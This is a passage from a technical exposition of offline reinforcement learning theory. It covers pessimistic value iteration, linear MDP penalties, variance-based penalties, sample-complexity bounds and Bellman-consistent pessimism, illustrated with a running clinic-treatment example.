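$$V_1^*(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[b_h(s_h,a_h) \mid s_1=s\right]$$

With one visit and one state, this is the bandit bound 2b(a*). With more visits, the penalties add up along the path that patients would take under the best policy. As in the bandit, the bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so PEVI does at least nearly as well as every policy whose path the data cover well.

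The intervals have to hold at all states and actions at once because the learned policy depends on the data. Nobody knows which states the policy will reach before seeing the data, and a single overestimate anywhere could lead the policy to choose the overestimated action.

A second dependence, that of V̂_{h+1} on the data, makes the intervals harder to build. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of a fixed function of the next state, but the clinic computes V̂_{h+1} from the later visits of the same patients whose records it uses at visit h. The clinic must therefore either make the penalty large enough to cover every value function the algorithm might produce or use separate patients for each visit.

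In the example, the bound is 2(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20 if the left branch is best. If the right branch is best, it is 1.79, which is useless because no patient can earn more than 1. The 0.20 bound is also not a 95% guarantee, because with a penalty of 1/√n, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a 73% probability that a single interval holds.

The clinic cannot calculate the general bound, because it would have to know the best policy's path. It can, however, use V̂_1, which is a lower bound on the learned policy's true value because the spurious correlation is at most zero. In the example, PEVI's estimate is 0.50 for a policy whose true value is 0.58.

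Jin, Yang and Wang call the bound's dependence on the best path alone an *oracle property*, because the algorithm benefits from good data on that path without knowing which path it is. Suppose there are few enough states to count, and both the transitions and the best policy are deterministic. With a penalty of β/√(N_h + 1), where N_h(s, a) counts the records of a pair at visit h, the bound becomes

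$$2\beta \sum_{h=1}^H \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h(s_h^*,a_h^*)+1}}$$

where (s*_h, a*_h) are the states and actions on the best path. Records elsewhere do not appear in it. Doctors who often made poor choices can thus leave data from which PEVI learns a much better policy than theirs. It isn't necessary for any one patient to have followed the whole best path, because the counts are separate for each visit.

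### Linear Markov decision processes

The general bound assumes that suitable penalties exist. Jin, Yang and Wang construct them for *linear* Markov decision processes, in which similar states and actions share data through d known features. Each state and action has a feature vector φ(s, a) of length at most 1, and both the mean reward and the transition probabilities are linear in it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_h \mid s,a] = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$$

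The learner knows φ but not θ_h or μ_h. There may be infinitely many states, as long as d numbers describe how each state-action pair behaves.

This assumption makes the backup of any function V linear in the features, however complicated V is. PEVI needs this because subtracting a penalty, truncating and maximizing leave V̂_{h+1} far from linear. Che makes the same point about the quantity the learner has to predict, which remains linear in the features after the subtraction. The learner can therefore estimate the backup by ridge regression, a version of least squares that discourages large coefficients. With K patients, indexed by τ, it computes

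$$\hat w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_{\tau=1}^K\left(r_h^\tau + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau) - \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top w\right)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

and estimates the backup as φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h. The penalty is

$$b_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \sum_{\tau=1}^K\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top + \lambda I$$

The matrix Λ_h measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space, and so generalizes the counts N_h(s, a). If each state-action pair has its own feature, Λ_h is diagonal with entries N_h(s, a) + λ, and the penalty is β/√(N_h(s, a) + λ).

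Suppose drug A has features (1, 0), drug B has (0, 1), and a combination whose effects are the average of theirs has (1/2, 1/2). With 100 records of each single drug and λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.10β for either drug and about 0.07β for the combination, although nobody has received it. The combination's penalty is smaller because all 200 records contribute to its estimate. A third drug with a feature of its own and no records would have a penalty of β.

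In Bayesian terms, φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ is the posterior variance of the prediction, given a normal prior on the coefficients and noise of variance 1. When this variance is small, it is roughly twice the information that one more record of that state and action would provide about the coefficients. PEVI subtracts its largest penalties where another record would be most informative, which is also where an online algorithm would add its largest bonuses.

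Jin, Yang and Wang proved that with λ = 1 and β = c·dH√(log(2dHK/δ)), for some constant c, these penalties are an uncertainty quantifier. Write u_h(s, a) for the square root in the penalty, so that b_h = βu_h. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore,

$$V_1^*(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) \le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[u_h(s_h,a_h) \mid s_1=s\right]$$

The theorem does not assume any coverage, so it still holds if the data miss the best path, but the right-hand side is then large. The patients do not have to be independent either. Doctors may choose treatments in any way that depends on past records, such as changing their prescriptions as they learn from earlier patients. The only requirement on the data is that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the true probabilities. A clinic would violate this if its doctors gave drug A mainly to patients who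 looked stronger and nobody recorded how strong they looked.

### The rate under good coverage

Let Σ_h(s) be the average of φφᵀ at visit h over patients who start in state s and follow the best policy. To get a rate in K, Jin, Yang and Wang assume that, with high probability,

$$\Lambda_h \succeq I + c^\dagger K\,\Sigma_h(s)$$

for some constant c† > 0, every visit and every starting state. The symbol ⪰ means that the left-hand matrix is at least as large in every direction. When each state and action has its own feature, this says that every pair appears in the data at least c† times as often as it would if all K patients followed the best policy. The constant 1/c† therefore plays the part of C*.

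Under this condition, the average of u_h along the best path is at most √(d/(c†K)) at each visit. Summing over H visits and multiplying by 2β gives a suboptimality of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^2}{\sqrt{K}}$$

up to logarithms, for fixed c†. If the best policy uses only r of the d directions, √r replaces one factor of √d. The dependence on coverage and sample size is the same as in the bandit, since the bound grows with √(1/c†) and shrinks with √K.

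The other factors greatly increase the amount of data needed. With ten features, twenty visits and c† = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the largest possible loss of 20 only after 400,000 patients. Poor coverage can still matter more than either factor. Steier cites a model with only five features but a C* of 10,000, and concludes that coverage is usually the binding constraint in offline reinforcement learning.

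### What the lower bound matches

Jin, Yang and Wang also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, there are a linear Markov decision process, a starting state and a dataset for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V_1^* - V_1^{\hat\pi}}{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[u_h(s_h,a_h)\right]}\right] \ge c'$$

where c′ > 0 is a constant that does not depend on d, H or K. The outer expectation is over the random outcomes in the dataset.

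An adversary who could choose the data freely would make every algorithm do badly by leaving out the best treatment. Dividing the loss by the uncertainty along the best path makes a large loss count for less when the data cover that path poorly. The theorem is therefore about a weighted worst case, whereas the bandit theorem fixed C* and took the worst case of the loss itself.

The proof extends the argument about two bandits that look the same. At the first visit, the clinic chooses among at least three treatments. Each leads either to permanent recovery, with a reward of 1 at every remaining visit, or to permanent illness, with a reward of 0. The treatment with a slightly higher chance of recovery than the others is treatment 1 in one version of the problem and treatment 2 in the other.

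Suppose there are three treatments and 21 visits, and the records contain 500 patients on each of the first two treatments and none on the third. The construction in the proof sets the two chances of recovery to about 0.505 and 0.495. A wrong choice loses 0.19 over the remaining 20 visits. Even the best rule, which picks whichever of the two treatments did better in the records, is wrong about 38% of the time and loses 0.07 on average. The sum in the denominator is about 0.94, so the ratio is about 0.08.

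In this construction, the ratio does not approach zero as the number of records grows. The proof makes the gap between the two chances smaller when there are more records, so the unavoidable loss and the uncertainty along the best path both shrink like 1/√K. The proof also assumes that the numbers of records for the two rival treatments are within a constant factor of each other. The theorem therefore shows that hard datasets of this kind exist, but not that every dataset is equally hard.

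PEVI's guarantee is that the same ratio is at most 2β with high probability. The two theorems match in how the loss depends on coverage of the best path, including the 1/√K rate, but they leave a gap of β, which is of order dH up to logarithms. With ten features and twenty visits, dH is 200. Since the loss shrinks like 1/√K, making up a factor of 200 would take 40,000 times as many patients. Jin, Yang and Wang call PEVI minimax optimal "up to multiplicative factors of the dimension and horizon", which is looser than the usual standard of optimality up to constants and logarithms.

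The gap is very large in the problem with 21 visits. Even if the constant c in β were only 1, 2β would be about 820 for δ = 0.05, and the bound on the loss would be about 770, although the loss cannot exceed 20. This is partly because the penalties are designed for every linear problem and not tailored to this one. Jin, Yang and Wang also analyze a version of PEVI that uses the fact that recovery and illness are permanent, and so applies a penalty only at the first visit. Its bound for the same data is 3.9. In general, tailored penalties remove the factor of d and leave a gap of order H.

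The two theorems also explain the claim in the paper's abstract that PEVI's policy is the "best effort" among all policies because no other can do better. No algorithm can keep the average ratio below c′ on every linear problem and dataset, and PEVI keeps the ratio below 2β on all of them with high probability. On a particular dataset, another policy may well do better. If the right branch in the two-visit example really yielded 0.80 and the left 0.60, PEVI would lose 0.20 and ordinary value iteration would lose nothing. A later section considers whether this kind of worst case favors pessimism over other methods.

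### Narrowing the gap

Much of the remaining gap comes from the dependence between V̂_{h+1} and the data. For a fixed value function, a β of order √d·H would be enough. But PEVI's intervals must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and each includes a penalty with its own d × d matrix. A union bound over all such matrices increases β by another factor of √d.

Splitting the patients into H groups, one for each visit, avoids this extra loss. Jin, Yang and Wang use the technique to extend PEVI to kernel methods, which can have infinitely many features. But each estimate then uses only K/H patients, which multiplies the loss by √H. For linear problems, splitting therefore helps when there are fewer visits than features.

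*Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) removes the extra √d without splitting the data. It divides the estimation error into a part for the true value function V*_{h+1} and a part for the difference V̂_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}. Because V*_{h+1} doesn't depend on the data, the narrower interval applies to the first part. The second part still needs the wide interval, but with enough data the difference becomes so small that this interval adds little to the error bound. The algorithm is PEVI with a smaller β.

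They then give less weight to records with more variable outcomes, which the next section explains for problems with countable states. With these weights, their upper bound matches a sharper lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) had earlier reported the same rate, but Xiong and colleagues found that its proof implicitly relies on the data from different visits being independent, which is unrealistic when the records follow the same patients from visit to visit.

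For their stronger result, Xiong and colleagues assume that the behavior policy explores every direction of feature space, a form of uniform coverage that PEVI's original guarantee does not need. They measure this coverage by κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ in the data, taken at the visit where that eigenvalue is lowest. The number of patients must also be at least of order d²H⁶/κ. Since κ cannot exceed 1/d, ten features and twenty visits would require at least 64 billion patients, ignoring constants and logarithms.

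## Variance-based penalties and the number of samples needed

A problem is called *tabular* when it has few enough states for the learner to estimate each state-action pair from that pair's own records. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed this case for discounted problems with an algorithm called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds). It works like PEVI, but a discounted problem has no last step to start from, so VI-LCB starts with values of zero and repeats the pessimistic backup until further rounds barely change the values.

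"Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning: A Tale of Pessimism" proved that VI-LCB reaches an average suboptimality of ε with SC\*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's lower bound for C\* ≥ 2, again ignoring constants and logarithms, is only SC\*/((1−γ)³ε²). With γ = 0.9, S = 100, C\* = 2 and ε = 1, the upper bound is 20 million records and the lower bound is 200,000. With γ = 0.99, they differ by a factor of 10,000.

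### Where the extra factors come from

As with PEVI, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best path. For a discounted problem, this means

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\, b(s,\pi^*(s))$$

apart from a small error for stopping after finitely many rounds. Here d\*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s.

Next-state values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so a Hoeffding penalty based on n records is about 1/((1−γ)√n). If a round of the algorithm uses m records, coverage ensures that about md\*(s)/C\* or more of them show the best action in state s. The average penalty along the best path is then at most

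$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{m\,d^*(s)}} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{m}}$$

Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) and setting the result equal to ε gives m = SC\*/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which accounts for four of the five factors.

The fifth factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from splitting the data. VI-LCB runs for log N/(1−γ) rounds and uses a fresh batch of records in each, so the batch size m is about (1−γ)N/log N. With 20 million records and γ = 0.9, there are 169 batches of about 118,000. Without splitting, Rashidinejad and colleagues would have needed a union bound over value functions, which multiplies the number of samples needed by S.

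They suspected that a variance-based penalty, combined with a technique called variance reduction, would close the gap. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) closed it with a variance-based penalty, without splitting the data or using variance reduction.

### The Bernstein penalty

Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest possible spread of outcomes, while Bernstein's uses their actual variance. For n outcomes between 0 and R with standard deviation σ, Bernstein's margin is roughly σ/√n + R/n.

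Suppose next-state values can range from 0 to 10, but patients on drug A move to states whose values have a standard deviation of only 1. With 400 records, and ignoring constant factors, the Hoeffding margin is 0.5 and the Bernstein margin is 0.075.

The term R/n protects against a variance estimate that is too low by chance. If a drug sends one patient in ten to a state worth 0 and the rest to a state worth 5, there is a 35% chance that ten records show only the good outcome, which makes the estimated variance zero.

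Li and colleagues use the penalty

$$b(s,a;V) = \min\left\{\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{c_b L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{s,a}(V)}{N(s,a)}},\ \frac{2c_b L}{(1-\gamma)N(s,a)}\right\},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\} + \frac{5}{N}$$

where L = log(N/((1−γ)δ)), and V̂ar is the variance of V(s′) over the recorded next states. The proof works for any constant c_b of at least 144. The penalty never needs to exceed 1/(1−γ) by more than a little, since no value is larger than that, and 5/N covers small numerical errors.

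Variance-based penalties save a factor of 1/(1−γ) even in the worst case, because the variance cannot be large at every step. With H visits, the variances at the individual visits add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4 because the total lies between 0 and H. A single visit can have a variance of that size, but the average over the H visits is at most H/4. For example, in the problem where the first treatment leads to permanent recovery or permanent illness, all the variance comes from the first visit.

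In the discounted case, the average variance under the optimal policy is likewise of order 1/(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ)². The proof must use V̂, a pessimistic estimate for which the variance identity doesn't hold exactly. Li and colleagues bound the discrepancy by a multiple of the average penalty. The average penalty then appears on both sides of an inequality, which they rearrange to bound the penalty.

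The argument relies on additive rewards. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) points out that existing analyses therefore do not extend directly to its risk-sensitive objective.

### Using every record in every round

The algorithm of Li and colleagues, also called VI-LCB, takes the reward function as known and has four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a) by their frequencies in all N records. For a pair with no records, set each probability to 1/S.
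2. Start with a score Q̂(s, a) of 0 for every pair.
3. Let V̂(s) be the highest score in state s. Replace each score with r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V̂ under P̂, minus b(s, a; V̂), or with 0 if the result is negative.
4. Repeat step 3, then choose the action with the highest score in each state.

Li and colleagues proved that the scores converge for γ ≥ 1/2 even though the penalty changes with V̂, because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and N = 200,000 records, 138 rounds bring every score to within 1/N of its limit.

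Reusing the records makes V̂ statistically dependent on the data again, because after a few rounds V̂ reflects every record, including those from state s.

Li and colleagues solve this problem with a *leave-one-out* argument. They compare the clinic with a second one that has the same data except for the records from state s. In the second clinic, patients who reach s stay there and collect a fixed reward u at every step. Its values don't depend on the missing records, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. For the right u, every state has the same value in both clinics.

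The right u depends on the missing records, but it is a single number, so the proof can take a union bound over a fine grid of possible u's. This adds only a logarithmic term. The second clinic is used only in the proof, so the algorithm never computes its values.

The algorithm can find a good policy from far fewer records than are needed to estimate the transition probabilities. With 10,000 states and ten actions, there are a billion of these probabilities, but for γ = 0.9, C\* = 2 and ε = 1 the rate is only 20 million records. The algorithm needs accurate averages of one function, V̂, and errors in individual probabilities can largely cancel in such an average.

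### How closely the bounds match

For any ε up to 1/(1−γ), Li and colleagues proved that the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1−2δ if N is at least SC\*/((1−γ)³ε²) times a constant and the logarithm of NS/((1−γ)δ). They also proved that if N is below a smaller constant times SC\*/((1−γ)³ε²), there are two problems such that every algorithm has at least a 1/8 chance of losing more than ε in one of them. (They state both theorems for a refined version of C\*, described below.)

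The lower bound holds only for ε up to 1/(42(1−γ)), or about 0.24 for γ = 0.9, so it doesn't cover the example with ε = 1. For ε = 0.2, the rate shared by both bounds gives 5 million records. With the paper's explicit constants and δ = 0.05, the lower bound shows that at least about 200 records are needed, while the upper bound guarantees this accuracy only with more than 600 trillion. Li and colleagues describe these constants as conservative.

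The penalty has the same problem. With c_b = 144, 200,000 records and γ = 0.9, any state-action pair with fewer than about 5,000 records gets the maximum penalty and a score of 0. If there are 100 states, the average state has only 2,000 records across all its actions.

Chen and colleagues compare the offline rate with the rate for a simulator, which lets the learner draw any number of samples from any state and action. The simulator rate is S|A|/((1−γ)³ε²), which has the number of actions, |A|, where the offline rate has C\*. With ten actions and C\* = 2, the offline rate is a fifth of the simulator rate. However, the two rates come with different guarantees. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) require the simulator's policy to be near-optimal from every starting state, but the offline policy only on average over starting states.

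The older analysis still gives a better bound for nearly expert data. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that when C\* exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/N, the loss is at most of order S/((1−γ)⁴N). This bound shrinks like 1/N, while the bound of Li and colleagues shrinks like 1/√N even at C\* = 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that VI-LCB is optimal for data that falls between expert data and data with C\* clearly above 1.

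### Burn-in cost

When each patient has H visits, the transition probabilities can differ from visit to visit, so H times as many must be estimated. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) showed that VI-LCB with Hoeffding penalties and a separate group of patients for each visit needs H⁵SC\*/ε² patients, or H⁶SC\*/ε² records. The lower bound is H⁴SC\*/ε² records. Of the two extra factors of H, the Hoeffding penalties add one and splitting the patients into groups adds the other.

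PEVI-Adv uses Bernstein penalties and variance reduction. It runs ordinary VI-LCB on a third of the episodes to get a reference value function. It then uses another third, without splitting it further, to estimate the average of this reference at every step. It still has to split the last third into H parts, one per step, but uses them only to estimate the difference between the current values and the reference. If the reference is good, that difference is small and a rough estimate is enough.

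A good reference takes a lot of data, however. An algorithm's *burn-in cost* is the sample size it needs before its guarantee becomes optimal. For PEVI-Adv, this is H⁹SC\* records, or about 100 trillion when H = 20, S = 100 and C\* = 2.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of Q-learning, which never estimates transition probabilities. Q-learning goes through the records one at a time and moves the score of each recorded pair toward the observed reward plus the current value of the next state. Their version also subtracts a penalty in each update. It uses little memory, and with variance reduction its burn-in cost is H⁶SC\*, or about 13 billion records in the same example.

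Li and colleagues eliminated the burn-in cost. The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses H = 20, S = 100 and C\* = 2.

| Method | Records needed | Optimal for ε up to | Records for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty | H⁶SC\*/ε² | Never | 12.8 billion |
| PEVI-Adv | H⁴SC\*/ε² + H^6.5 SC\*/ε | H^−2.5 (0.0006) | 57 billion |
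| Pessimistic Q-learning | H⁶SC\*/ε² | Never | 12.8 billion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning, variance reduction | H⁴SC\*/ε² + H⁵SC\*/ε | 1/H (0.05) | 670 million |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein penalty | H⁴SC\*/ε² | H (20) | 32 million |

PEVI-Adv's rate is optimal for very small ε, but at ε = 1 its guarantee is worse than that of the simpler Hoeffding method.

As with PEVI, V̂_{h+1} comes from later visits of the same patients, and the number of patients in each state at visit h+1 depends on what happened at visit h. Li and colleagues handle this dependence by subsampling, which avoids splitting the patients H ways.

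The algorithm splits the patients into just two halves. It uses the second half only to count how often each state occurs at each visit, and lowers each count by a safety margin. It then draws that many records of the state at random from the first half. Because the counts come from other patients, they carry no information about the transitions in the first half, and the drawn records behave like independent samples.

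The safety margin discards a large share of the data when data are scarce. For H = 20, S = 100 and δ = 0.05, it reduces a count of 10,000 to about 6,700, and a state with fewer than about 1,060 records in the second half contributes nothing. These losses affect only constants and logarithmic factors in the theorem.

Xie and colleagues also proved that a learner that knows the behavior policy and can collect new data still needs at least H³S·min(C\*, |A|)/ε² episodes in the worst case, up to a constant factor. If C\* is no larger than the number of actions, the best offline method already achieves this rate.

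### Clipped coverage

Li and colleagues state their theorems for the clipped ratio

$$C^*_{\text{clipped}} = \max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^*(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)}$$

which is never larger than C\*. It differs from C\* only for pairs that the best policy visits more than 1/S of the time. In a clinic with 100 states, a state where patients spend half their time counts as if they spent 1% of their time there.

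C\* is never below 1, but clipping can make the numerators sum to less than 1, so the clipped ratio can fall as low as about 1/S. Li and colleagues give an example in which the best policy spends nearly all its time in one state. For S = 100, it visits each other state one time in a million, and each of those states makes up one in 10,000 records in the dataset. C\* is then 1.01 and the clipped ratio is 0.0101.

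The product SC\*_clipped in the sample size is therefore about 1 instead of 100. The usual rate includes the factor S because the algorithm must learn good actions in S states that all matter, and here only one state matters much. Li and colleagues caution that real data often lack this structure.

Like C\*, the clipped ratio is unknown to the learner. For example, suppose K patients each receive one of two initial treatments, A or B, and each patient receives B with probability 1/K. The ratio is K if B is better and about 1 if B is worse. For large K, there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the data received B, in which case no method can tell whether the ratio is K or about 1.

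### A test on a gambling problem

Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a standard problem in which a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on coin flips that come up heads 45% of the time. The game ends when the gambler reaches 50 dollars, has nothing left, or has made 100 bets. Only reaching 50 dollars earns a reward. The dataset contained N independent samples for each combination of balance, bet and time step.

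Averaged over ten trials with N = 50, VI-LCB came closer to the best policy than ordinary value iteration from every starting balance. It also did better at every sample size from 54 to 22,026, especially at small ones. On a log-log plot, its loss had a slope of −0.502, close to the −0.5 the theorem predicts.

The experiment doesn't test the paper's main advance. It doesn't compare against a Hoeffding version or vary the horizon, so it provides no evidence about the powers of H. The data also cover every action, whereas the theory is mainly about data that do not. The experiment sets c_b = 0.05 in the penalty, while the finite-horizon theorem requires a sufficiently large constant, for which 16 is enough. The variance part of the penalty is therefore about 18 times smaller than it would be with c_b = 16.

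### A bound that adapts to the problem

Steier concludes from these results that C\* is the right measure of how hard coverage makes a tabular problem. That holds for the worst case, but C\* is the largest of many ratios, and the others may be much smaller. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, proved a bound that uses each pair's own coverage and variance. Their algorithm is PEVI with a Bernstein penalty. With n patients, its loss is at most of order

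$$\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a} d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(r_h+V^*_{h+1})}{n\,\mu_h(s,a)}} + \frac{H^3}{n\,\bar d_m}$$

up to logarithms, where d̄_m is the smallest nonzero probability of any pair in the data. The sum covers only pairs that can appear in the data, and n must be at least of order 1/d̄_m.

Suppose the earlier example, in which the first treatment leads to permanent recovery or permanent illness, now has 20 visits and a million patients. The best treatment has a 50% chance of success, half the patients received it, and the others received one that is almost as good. Only the first visit has any variance, so the sum is 0.013 and the remainder is 0.016, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yin and Wang's bound for the same method with Hoeffding penalties is 0.57.

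In a deterministic problem, the sum is zero and the loss shrinks like 1/n. If only a few visits are random, only those visits contribute to the sum. In the worst case, the sum still gives the optimal sample size, on the order of H³SC\*/ε² patients.

Rare treatments can make the bound useless, even if the best policy never uses them. If one patient in 100,000 received some third treatment, the remainder would rise to 800, although a patient's total reward cannot exceed 20. Li and colleagues later obtained the same leading term with a remainder of order (H³SC\*/n)^(3/4), which does not depend on the rarest state-action pair. In this example, which has three states, that remainder is about 0.10.

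Yin and Wang also proved a lower bound for each problem: for any problem, there is another such that no algorithm can do well on both. The bound has the same form as their sum but is smaller by a factor of √(H/d̄_m), or 6.3 in the example without the rare treatment. They attribute this difference to their proof technique. A stronger kind of optimality, in which one algorithm is near the best possible on every problem, is impossible even for bandits, as a later section explains.

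The upper bound also extends to data that miss part of the best policy's path, but it then includes a constant that more data cannot remove. This constant is the expected number of visits from the one at which the best policy leaves the recorded states and actions through the last. If the policy has a 10% chance of leaving them at the tenth of 20 visits, the constant is 1.1, because each patient for whom this happens could lose the rewards of eleven visits.

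## Confidence sets when there are too many states to count

As in contextual bandits, counting records per state fails when almost no two patients match. Sixty yes-or-no facts about a patient already give about 10¹⁸ states, so nearly every state-action pair a policy might use has no records and would get the same penalty. To learn anything, the clinic must assume that some patients' records are informative about other patients.

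Linear Markov decision processes make this assumption through known features. A more general approach is to fix a *function class* ℱ, a set of candidate functions f(s, a) that predict a patient's total future reward. The candidates might be all the functions a particular neural network can represent. The number of records needed then depends on log|ℱ| instead of S, because a union bound over the candidates replaces one over the states. A million candidates contribute a factor of only about 14. Infinite classes need another measure of size, such as the number of features d for linear functions.

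### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected total reward of a patient who receives treatment a in state s and is treated according to policy π afterward. The class is *realizable* if it contains Q^π for every policy π that the learner considers. Some theorems assume only that it contains Q\*, the function for the best policy.

In ordinary regression, realizability is enough. The candidate with the smallest average squared error approaches the truth as data accumulate. Sequential problems are harder because a record shows one reward and the next state, but not the total that follows. The learner has to check whether a candidate is consistent with itself from one visit to the next. Define

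$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma f(s',\pi) \mid s,a\right]$$

where f(s′, π) is the average of f(s′, a′) over the actions that π takes in s′. The difference f − 𝒯^πf is the *Bellman error* of f, and Q^π is the only function for which it is zero everywhere.

The obvious estimate of this error, the average squared gap between f(s, a) and r + f(s′, π), can favor the wrong function even with unlimited data. Suppose a treatment at the first visit leads half of the patients to a state with reward 1 at the second visit, and the other half to a state with reward 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 at the first visit, and 1 and 0 at the second. The correct function misses by 0.5 on every first-visit record and is exact on every second-visit record, so with equal numbers of each, its average squared gap is 0.125. A candidate that also assigns 0.5 to the first visit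 but values the two later states at 0.75 and 0.25 misses by 0.25 on every record, which gives it a lower average of 0.0625.

The squared gap includes the randomness of the next state, and a candidate can reduce it by making the next states look alike. Jiang and Xie describe a remedy from a 2008 paper by Antos and colleagues, which subtracts the smallest squared gap that any function in the class achieves for the same targets:

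$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\right)^2 - \min_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(g(s_i,a_i)-y_i\right)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i+\gamma f(s_i',\pi)$$

In the example, the correct function now scores 0 and the wrong one 0.031.

For this to work, ℱ has to contain the best predictor of the targets, 𝒯^πf. The assumption that 𝒯^πf belongs to ℱ whenever f does is called *Bellman completeness*. In regression, a richer class can only improve the best fit, but adding one function f to a complete class can make it incomplete, because 𝒯^πf may lie outside the enlarged class. An analyst who suspects the class is too small therefore can't simply enlarge it.

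### A penalty for every pair or one set of functions

PEVI subtracts a penalty at every state and action, so it needs a confidence interval for each prediction, which is hard to get outside linear regression. It also needs a stronger assumption than completeness, because the function it backs up may no longer belong to ℱ after the subtraction. Theorists therefore usually assume that ℱ contains the backup of every function. Jiang and Xie show that if ℱ consists of all linear functions of some features, only linear Markov decision processes satisfy this assumption.

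Separate penalties can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the reward of drug A changes linearly with age, and nearly all the records come from middle-aged patients. The records show that the drug's average reward at middle age is 0.5, but the reward for the oldest patients could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because the relationship is linear, the reward for the youngest patients is above 0.5 by as much as the reward for the oldest is below it, or the reverse. Drug B is known to give 0.4 at every age. If half of future patients are the oldest age and half the youngest, a separate lower bound for each patient gives drug A a score of 0.2 in both groups, and the clinic picks drug B. But no straight line that passes through 0.5 at middle age gives 0.2 at both ends, and on every line that fits the records, giving drug A to everybody yields an average reward of 0.5, which is higher than drug B's 0.4.

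Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) note in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* that, for a single decision, PEVI chooses a new worst-case set of coefficients in every state, while a method that judges whole policies can use one worst case for all the states together. However, the whole-policy method's guarantee applies only to a stated mix of patients, while PEVI's holds for every mix. If drug A in fact gives the young 0.2, a clinic that later sees only young patients will regret choosing it.

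### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea of a single worst case to sequential problems. Their method takes a function class ℱ, a set Π of policies and a threshold ε, and has three steps:

1. For each policy π, keep every function in ℱ whose estimated Bellman error Ê(f, π) is at most ε. The functions that remain are the policy's *version space*, ℱ_{π,ε}.
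2. Score the policy by the lowest value that any remaining function gives it in the initial state s₀.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In one line,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi)$$

The method applies pessimism only at the initial state. Later states have no penalties, but the functions that remain in the confidence set must roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, so a function can assign a low value to the initial state only if lower values or rewards later account for it. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses this method as the backbone of its algorithm for learning offline from human preferences.

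The threshold has to be large enough that no version space loses its true value function. Xie, Cheng and colleagues use

$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + 39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$$

where V_max is the largest possible value and ε_ℱ measures how far ℱ is from realizability. With a million functions, a million policies, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, a million records and a realizable class, ε is 0.43. The version space then includes functions whose Bellman error is typically around 0.65, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises ε by only 13%, since δ appears inside a logarithm that the sizes of ℱ and Π dominate. The second term is more troublesome. The clinic would have to know how wrong its function class is, and more records don't make that term smaller.

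### The guarantee

When every version space contains the true value function, each policy's score is a lower bound on its value. The four-line proof for bandits then applies again, and the loss against any policy π in Π is at most J(π) minus the score of π. Let f be the function that gives π its score. If ℱ is realizable and complete,

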